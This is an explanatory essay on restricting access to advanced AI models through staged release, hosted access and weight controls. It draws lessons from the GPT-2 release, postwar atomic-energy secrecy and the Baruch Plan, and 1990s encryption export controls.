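# Restricting access to advanced AI: the public-interest arguments for and against controlled release

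## What can be restricted, and by whom

Controlled release means making an AI model available only to chosen users, in stages or under conditions. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, have used it on and off since 2019, and governments have since begun to demand it, review it and attach legal conditions to it. The case for it starts from the fact that these models are dual-use, or useful for both good and harmful ends. For example, a model that can find a security flaw in a program helps both the program's maintainers and intruders.

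Whether a restriction is wise depends largely on what it restricts. "Access to AI" can mean knowing how to build a model, having a copy of one, or using one that runs on a company's computers. A measure that restricts one of these may have no effect on another.

### Methods, weights and hosted access

Developers build a model by applying methods (algorithms, training techniques and research findings) to a large body of data. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run a copy of the model. Most users instead have hosted access, which means the weights stay on the developer's servers. The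 user sends a request through an app or a programming interface (API) and receives only the answer.

| | Copying | Recall | Observing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Easy to pass on; costly to turn into a model | Impossible once others know them | Very hard |
| Weights | As easy as copying a large file | Impossible once others have downloaded them | Impossible for the developer on other people's machines |
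| Hosted access | Users receive outputs, never the model | The host can cut off a user or withdraw the model | The host can log and inspect requests |

Methods spread through papers, conversation and people who change jobs. The expense of using them slows this spread, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That expense does not slow the spread of weights, because the costly development is already done. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can take down a file of weights, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers. It does not stop a determined one who finds a copy elsewhere.

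*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can still do after a model's release: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) and retire the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy, and cannot make people install a repair.

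Hosting provides less control than the table suggests. A rival can train another model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation, which copies some of its abilities without access to the weights. Attackers could also steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. Hosts can also read requests without knowing their purpose. If a user asks a model to find flaws in a piece of software, the host often cannot tell whether the user has any right to probe it.

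### Permission to develop, to hold and to use

Toh and Jain criticize the usual debate over "open" and "closed" AI for conflating how capable a system may become with who may obtain it. Having a model's weights is also very different from using the model on someone else's servers. There are therefore three separate permissions to consider: to develop a model, to hold its weights and to use it.

A measure usually restricts only one of development, possession of the weights, and use. A cap on training compute restricts development, but everyone can keep using existing models. A ban on exporting weights restricts who may hold them, but foreign customers might still use the model over the internet unless the ban also covers that. When a company checks its customers' identities, it restricts use by people who would never have held the weights.

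In practice, permission to hold a model's weights gives the holder most other forms of access too. The holder can run the model and can also fine-tune it (train it further on new data) at a small fraction of the original cost. A licence may forbid some of this without preventing it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence ruled out military use of its open-weight models, which nonetheless allegedly ended up in Chinese military work. Permission to use a hosted model allows much less. Some hosts sell fine-tuning through their own interface, which lets customers adapt a model without holding its weights, and the host can still withdraw the adapted model.

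### From internal models to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use seven levels, partly to separate models whose weights anyone may download (open-weight models) from those whose developers also publish the training code and data. People often call both "open source", but most published models are only open-weight. Four positions on the scale matter most for control.

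The most restricted models are those that only their developer uses. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described an "unreleased research version of Claude" that had improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased version to prove the hypothesis itself, and the public received the mathematics but not the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would restrict everyone except the developer, but it would not remove the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills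 traces some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

The next step on the scale is access for chosen partners, followed by hosted access for the general public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered at both levels under different names. Anyone may use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security work or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme. The scale therefore classifies arrangements between developer and user, and a single model can occupy two places on it at once. OpenAI runs a similar scheme. It gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to partners in government and business, according to Axios' *Anthropic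 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

At the open end of the range of release options, anyone may download a model's weights. A news digest hosted by KIT (2026), a German technical university, listed one such model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from the chip maker NVIDIA, among the open-weight launches of August 2026.

A developer can widen access to a model step by step and can restrict it again at any point before releasing the weights, but not afterwards. This is the reasoning behind staged release, in which a developer publishes a little, watches what happens and then decides about the rest.

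### GPT-2: a staged release in 2019

OpenAI tried restricting access to GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a system with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could write coherent paragraphs, usually after a few attempts, but sometimes made errors, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

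OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version of the model and a technical paper that disclosed much of the method, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss what such systems would mean.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). In the meantime, four research institutions studied possible misuse, bias and detection, with access under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. Before the full release, a student at the Technical University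 of Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to demonstrate that it could.

With the final release, OpenAI reported what it had learned:

- Survey participants gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish.
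- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They tried four ideologies.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.
- It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The last finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had been watching public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Even if there was no misuse, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or a model of this quality may never have posed much danger. OpenAI could not tell which from nine months of monitoring. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that AI researchers had been divided in the same way from the start, with some calling the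 decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The replications are firmer evidence. Once the method was public, withholding the weights gained OpenAI months at most, at a time when students could afford to repeat the work. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025.

### Who can restrict access

The developer of a model that nobody else has is the only party with direct control over it. It can withhold the model, choose its customers, write conditions into contracts, build in safeguards and revoke access. But it controls only its own models. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes an equivalent with minimal evaluation. Developers also have money at stake, and employees told Mills they fear that executives will put profit before safety.

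Governments can bind every developer in their territory. They can require tests and reports, or introduce licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority permits it. They have often used training compute to decide which models to cover, because a developer can measure it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Toh and Jain consider the measure coarse, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Governments can also control exports. US export controls apply inside the country too, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export". A state can also own the technology outright. It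 cannot easily govern a developer abroad, or a file that has already crossed the border.

An international body could in principle cover that gap. So far, international efforts rely mostly on evidence and persuasion. Bengio and colleagues assess risks but make no specific policy recommendations. The declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Paris had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Toh and Jain would like a standards body to publish criteria for who may use which systems, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet protocols. Inspections or binding limits would need a treaty that includes the countries with the leading developers.

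Once a capable model's weights are public, nobody controls access to it, whatever anyone intended. Society then has to limit the harm people can do with the model instead of restricting the model itself. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and organisations can repair vulnerable software and keep offline backups. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-enabled threats.

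### The arguments in dispute

One of the four arguments that recur in debates about these measures concerns public benefit. Wide access lets more people use a model for research, medicine or business, and lets outsiders find its faults. Restricting access denies those gains to many people who would have done no harm.

But the same access also carries dual-use risk. It may help a few people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and the damage could be very large. How much this counts against a particular release depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools.

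Restricting access can also concentrate power, because the company or state that decides who gets access gains power over everyone who comes to depend on the technology. Solaiman saw a tension across the whole range of release options, because steps that reduce the risk of misuse also tend to leave control in fewer hands.

The remaining argument is about enforceability. If rivals, foreign states or thieves can get the same capability, a restriction mainly burdens the people who obey it. An imperfect restriction may still delay access, as OpenAI hoped in 2019, and its value then depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use that time.

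## Atomic energy: state monopoly and secret research

After the Second World War the United States restricted access to atomic energy far more tightly than OpenAI later restricted GPT-2. The Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme, had built the atomic bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A year later Congress took the materials and factories into state ownership and made most of the knowledge secret. Atomic energy was dual-use too, since people also hoped it would provide cheap electricity and new medicines. The government kept tight control of the material for decades but lost control of important parts of the knowledge within a few years, and that difference limits what the case can teach about AI.

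### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In the 1940s that meant plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235, and producing either took enormous industrial plants. The US Congress based most of the controls in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on this material.

It first created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five civilian members the President appointed with the Senate's consent. Civilian control was the most disputed part of the bill, because the armed forces and many Republicans wanted a larger military role. Representatives of the War and Navy Departments could challenge the AEC's decisions, but the President made the final decision.

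The AEC became the sole owner of every plant that could make enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also owned all fissile material in the country, including any produced later, and had to compensate previous owners. Laboratories could hold some with the AEC's permission. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or export the mined ore. Nobody could make an atomic weapon without the AEC's authority.

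Congress wanted research to continue under this monopoly. It told the AEC to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research and development activity", and hospitals could also apply. No applicant could receive enough for a bomb, and the AEC had to recall material from anyone who handled it unsafely or used it for an undeclared purpose. This arrangement resembles hosted access to an AI model, which the host can also withdraw.

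The AEC could license commercial uses only after reporting to Congress and waiting 90 days, and it could not license any activity that produced fissile material as a by-product. Uranium reactors produce plutonium as they run, so this rule effectively excluded private nuclear power stations. Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons.

The Act was also the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or generating power from it, except what the AEC had cleared for publication. No official had to classify a document first, and the definition made no exception for scientists outside the government. An idea could therefore be secret from the moment someone had it, which is why lawyers call such information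 "born secret". Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty, and disclosing it with reason to believe this would help a foreign nation could carry up to ten years in prison.

### What the secrecy cost

One immediate drawback of the new Act was that it ended wartime cooperation with Britain. The British had started the first concerted bomb programme, then paused it and sent their experts to join the Manhattan Project as junior partners, and Canada had also contributed. Under the Act, Americans could not share even industrial information with another country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The two allies lost access to work they had helped to do, which caused a serious rift. Britain still developed the bomb, restarting its own programme and testing a device in October 1952. Congress had already begun to relax the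 ban in 1951 with *Public Law 235*, which allowed the government to give certain restricted data to other nations.

The Soviet Union, the main target of the secrecy, tested its first bomb in August 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes several leaks that helped it. Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist on the Manhattan Project, passed information directly to the Soviets. Days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the project, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed in 30,000 copies. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was otherwise intensely secretive, but he had supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets.

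Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy also damaged the government's own judgement. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but Groves usually said it would take twenty. His estimate relied partly on an effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, which he treated as a state secret, so other officials could not examine his reasoning. He could also win arguments by pointing out that his opponents did not know the facts. Largely because of him, President Truman came to expect a long monopoly, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

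In 1950 the AEC persuaded *Scientific American* to change the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. The AEC even kept its early work on the bomb from its own military liaison committee.

It is hard to know how long secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb. In 1946 Soviet engineers were struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale, and a drawing of a bomb would not have solved either problem. American scientists had tried to correct the popular belief in a single "atomic secret" by pointing out that the basic physics was already public and that the rest took industry, expertise and money. The industrial work probably delayed the Soviet Union more than any missing information did.

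### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

While Congress debated the Act, the US government was working on a proposal to give up its monopoly. The United Nations had set up a commission in January 1946 to study international control of atomic energy. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan to present to the commission.

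The consultants assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, since a country with its own uranium mines and enrichment plants could always claim a peaceful purpose. Their report of March 1946 therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a UN body that would own and run the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for producing fissile material. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also do research, including on weapons.

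Countries could keep ordinary power stations, which would run on "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for bombs. The Authority would spread its own plants among many countries, so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed. But denaturing did not work as the consultants hoped, and they did not settle what would happen to the existing American bombs.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch made the plan friendlier to business and much harsher on violators before he took it to the UN in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered a few days later with a very different plan.

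| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them under inspection or licence | Countries keep them |
| Plants with military uses | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them but may not make weapons |
| Punishment of violators | None specified | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
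| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies |
| American bombs | Handover in stages, with no date | Handover at the end of the process | Destruction within three months |

Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, which let any permanent member of the Security Council block UN action. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought removing the veto would achieve almost nothing, because the only serious sanction against a major power that broke the treaty would be the threat of war, and other countries could make that threat without a vote.

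The order of events was a more serious obstacle. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, while the United States would go on making bombs until late in the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were its secrecy about its research and its uranium, and that the Americans wanted it to reveal both before they decided whether to proceed. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since it required the United States to disarm almost immediately.

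Better negotiators might not have secured an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe see a basic conflict between transparency and security, because inspections thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet programme would also have shown the Americans where to attack. Nor did either side want an agreement very much. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to further concessions. In December ten countries voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

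Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Still, the changes they think might have saved international control are very large, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two powers.

Truman had signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, in the middle of the talks. Under the Act, a later international agreement would override it, so the national monopoly could have been temporary. Instead the monopoly became the basis of American policy, and an arms race followed. The two powers had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The UN dissolved its commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had a more modest task. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's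 nukes* (2026) describes its work as "partial measures" against the spread of weapons.

### From monopoly to licences

The Soviet and British tests ended the American monopoly, and American companies wanted to build power stations. Congress replaced the 1946 Act with *Public Law 703* (1954), known as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Private companies could now own reactors under licence from the AEC. Congress set procedures for construction permits and for changing or revoking licences, and it provided for hearings and judicial review, so the AEC no longer decided alone. Britain and France, by contrast, built their nuclear power stations under state ownership.

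The US government continued to own the fissile material until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership. Companies still needed a licence to hold it. The government could therefore control the material without owning it, at least once it had a working system of licences and inspections. The rules on restricted data stayed in force throughout.

The AEC now had to promote the nuclear industry and regulate it at the same time. During the 1960s a growing number of critics complained that its rules, including those on radiation protection, were too weak. In 1974 Congress decided to split the AEC, giving the regulation of civilian nuclear power to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons production to a separate agency. The AEC's members had no shareholders to satisfy, but they still wanted the industry to grow. A government that owned or sponsored frontier AI models might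 have a similar reason to be lenient about their safety.

This later period appeals to people who want licensing for AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that those on domestic safety rules were quite optimistic. Several recommend a single outside regulator. Wasil and colleagues would also require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below a fixed limit, as nuclear operators must.

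### *United States v. Progressive*

Congress had written the rules on restricted data broadly enough to cover a journalist with no access to secrets, and in 1979 the government tried to apply them to one. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, had figured out how a hydrogen bomb works by reading public sources, visiting weapons plants with permission and interviewing employees. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to publish his article to show that nuclear secrecy was futile and to encourage public debate.

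The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details in a draft. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government asked a federal court to stop publication. American courts very rarely allow this kind of order, called a prior restraint, because the First Amendment protects freedom of the press.

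The magazine's lawyers argued that the information was already public and that other countries had it or could get it. The government replied that some of it had never been public, and that even public facts could become dangerous when someone selected and combined them correctly. Bethe, whose article the AEC had censored in 1950, supported the government in a sworn statement.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren found that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." A country would still need a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and more quickly build a weapon that only five countries had at the time.

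Warren then weighed what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously harm press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be irreversible. He also doubted that the public needed technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy. He proposed mediation, and when that failed he issued the injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind in US history.

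The information came out anyway. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, where a declassification mistake had made it available. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's court papers had confirmed that Morland's design was essentially right, which nobody could have learned from public sources. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator, which the *Madison Press Connection* printed in September. The government dropped its case a day later, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether the government could use the born-secret rules in this way.

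Warren's argument about irreversible mistakes is strong, and it applies to the release of model weights, which a developer cannot recall. But it gives a court very little basis for judging how likely the harm is or how much an order would reduce it. The injunction delayed the article by about six months, while the lawsuit drew attention to the subject and confirmed part of the secret. The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged the two sides to settle out of court, warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, would raise the same problem.

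### Uranium, chips and model weights

Hatz most often meets the objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Zaidi and Dafoe think the comparison is worth making, but they list further differences. States controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies lead the development of AI. Hardly anyone had a commercial use for fissile material in 1946, so Congress could take it over without disrupting much. A similar takeover of AI would affect businesses and users all over the world.

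Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely alike. It gives people a vocabulary for discussing strategy and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. These are good reasons to study the history, but they are not evidence that any particular nuclear policy would work for AI. That depends on whether the thing being controlled behaves similarly in both cases.

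AI methods are most like restricted data, except that researchers have already published many of them. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect the rest to stay secret for long. In a study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, described by Hatz, Toby Ord argues that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would let key ideas out, so rival AI developers would remain close behind. He therefore advises against leaving safety research until just before the most powerful systems arrive, because the leading developer might have very little time to do it.

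Model weights have no good nuclear counterpart. Morland's readers would still have needed reactors, fissile material and a large industry to build a bomb, whereas people who download weights already have the finished model. A country that wants more plutonium also has to produce it, while copying a model costs almost nothing. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) emphasizes that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Inspectors can look for those materials and detect their radiation, but they have nothing comparable to look for when a model is a file on a private computer.

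Advanced AI chips are the closest match to fissile material. They are physical objects, few companies can make them, and developers need very large numbers of them to train a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that these traits give governments a means of control that data and algorithms do not. They also point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that published weights could undermine controls on hardware. Someone with too few chips to train a powerful model might still have enough to run one that another developer has published. Controls on chips can therefore slow development much more reliably than they can prevent use.

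Hatz also describes a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to levels that nuclear inspectors have managed before, though governments would need to focus on chips and prepare the technical methods and institutions in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supplements its draft treaty with proposals for locating and monitoring existing AI chips.

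Some people would go further and revive the idea of an international owner. Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers an international monopoly as an alternative because limiting the spread of AI may work less well than limiting the spread of nuclear weapons did. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The lack of precedent is a reason to look beyond ordinary arms control, but it also makes a monopoly look hard to achieve, since the same powers would have to give up even more.

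Signore Galilei draws the opposite lesson from 1946, that partial, targeted controls may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The later history of arms control supports this view. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because the two superpowers could by then destroy each other and had a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. China would have similar reasons to reject an AI agreement that preserved an American lead.

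Even with a fair offer, a country might be less willing to stop at a given level of AI than at a given number of bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody can see a similar plateau for AI. The negotiators of 1946 also had the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as evidence of what they were trying to prevent, while several authors in Hatz's review observe that governments have no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI.

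## Encryption: the export controls of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside governments and armed forces used it. When academics began to publish on the subject, US officials sought the kind of legal control over their research that they claimed over nuclear secrets. They failed, and then restricted products instead of ideas, mainly through export law.

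In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' association that a talk on such work by Hellman's group at Stanford could violate export law. The university consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead. The NSA then hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion. Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) says that the government soon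 realised it could still control which products people used.

### Export licences and short keys

US law classed encryption as a munition, along with artillery. A company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a State Department licence for each sale, naming the product and the final customer. Approval took weeks or months, and a company that sold through dealers often did not know who the final customer was. Ordinary dual-use goods, such as vehicles and civilian aircraft, came under looser Commerce Department rules, which took account of whether foreign suppliers would replace American ones. The munitions law had no such test, so officials could block a sale even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

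As businesses began to need encryption, officials tried to separate civilian from military systems by strength. This worked badly, because a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department nevertheless made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Products that used two approved algorithms could get quick export approval if their keys were 40 bits or shorter.

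A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length in the US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) times as many. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could crack a 40-bit key in about a month. At that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken more than 5,000 years.

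Attackers could use more than one computer, however. In 1997 RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, later built a machine to win one of them.

| Key | Who broke it | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, January 1997 | About 250 university computers | 3.5 hours |
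| 56-bit | Volunteers, June 1997 | Thousands of computers linked over the internet | 96 days |
| 56-bit | EFF, July 1998 | One machine costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |

The EFF's machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Encryption within the export limit had offered poor protection from the start, and it became weaker every year as computers improved.

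Even so, 40-bit encryption could have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. It cannot do this well if most messages are encrypted, even weakly.

The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive, and it made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting the inferior product. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone. Diffie and Landau call export control "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of cryptography both at home and abroad.

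### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the White House proposed to give people strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. Government engineers had designed the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit key and which manufacturers could put in telephones. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Each encrypted call would carry data identifying the chip, so that investigators with legal authority could look up its key.

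*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes an immediate backlash against key escrow from technical experts, industry and privacy advocates. Escrow would have concentrated power, since anyone who controlled the stored keys, or stole a copy of them, could decrypt everyone's calls.

The design also had a flaw, which the computer scientist Matt Blaze found in 1994. A chip checked the identifying field with a checksum, a number meant to reveal tampering, that was only 16 bits long. So a user could try forged fields until one passed, and then have strong encryption that investigators could not unlock. The government had adopted Clipper as a standard, but hardly anyone bought it.

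Officials kept promoting escrow in software, with certified third parties holding the keys. For a time they offered to let companies export stronger encryption if the companies kept keys that the government could obtain. They eventually dropped that condition too, under pressure from industry and public-interest groups.

### PGP and Phil Zimmermann

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no experience in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and released it for free in 1991. It combined several well-known techniques and used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad.

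A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation. MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily convert back into a working file. The government did not challenge the publisher, although a foreign buyer could get the same program from the book as from a disk.

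Commercial software companies generally obeyed the export rules because they sold products and could lose their licences. Zimmermann gave his program, PGP, away for free, and prosecuting him would not have removed the copies already on foreign computers. PGP was therefore an early example of the problem that open-weight models pose.

### Why the government loosened the rules

In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Some State Department staff moved to Commerce as well, so companies suspected that little would change. The government then raised the permitted key lengths in steps. In September 1999 it announced that it would remove almost all restrictions on retail encryption products of any key length, and it issued the new rules in January 2000.

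Foreign competition was one reason. By the mid-1990s, encryption made outside the United States was widely available, and experts predicted billions of dollars in lost American sales. The growth of online shopping and banking also led many more companies to want strong encryption. Kehl and colleagues add that the government had little evidence that the controls were working.

Court cases probably mattered as well. The legal commentary *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of easing the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The September 1999 announcement came four months after a federal appeals court ruled against the controls, which fits that account. But industry had been lobbying for the same change for years, so it is hard to tell how much the courts contributed.

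Most encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence for export anywhere except Canada, unless an exception applied, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). One new exception covered publicly available source code, but the publisher had to tell the government where to find the code.

### The flaws of 2015

Weak ciphers remained in software after the legal limits ended. In the 1990s, programmers had built "export-grade" options into browsers and web servers so that American products could communicate with the versions sold abroad. Many of those options were still there in 2015, when researchers disclosed two ways to exploit them.

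The FREAK attack, announced in March 2015, let someone who could tamper with a connection trick a browser and a server into using a 512-bit public key, the longest the old export rules had allowed. Public keys have to be much longer than the keys discussed above, because attackers have better ways to break them than trying every possibility. By then anyone could break a 512-bit key in hours with about $100 of rented computing power.

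Logjam, announced in May, was a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. Many servers shared the same 512-bit number, and after a week of calculation on it, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. They estimated that they could attack connections to 7% of the million most popular websites.

The people exposed in 2015 included many Americans, whose communications the export rules were supposed to help protect. Deliberately weakening a widely used product therefore creates a risk that a simple ban does not, because the weak version may stay in use long after the government reverses its policy if other software has come to rely on it.

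### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had described it in a scientific paper and in source code, and later wrote instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. The department said that the paper was exempt only after he sued in 1995.

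In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, the kind of restraint that had stopped *The Progressive* from printing its hydrogen-bomb article. They first decided that source code can be speech, because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer directly. The judges answered that expression keeps its protection even when it also has a practical function.

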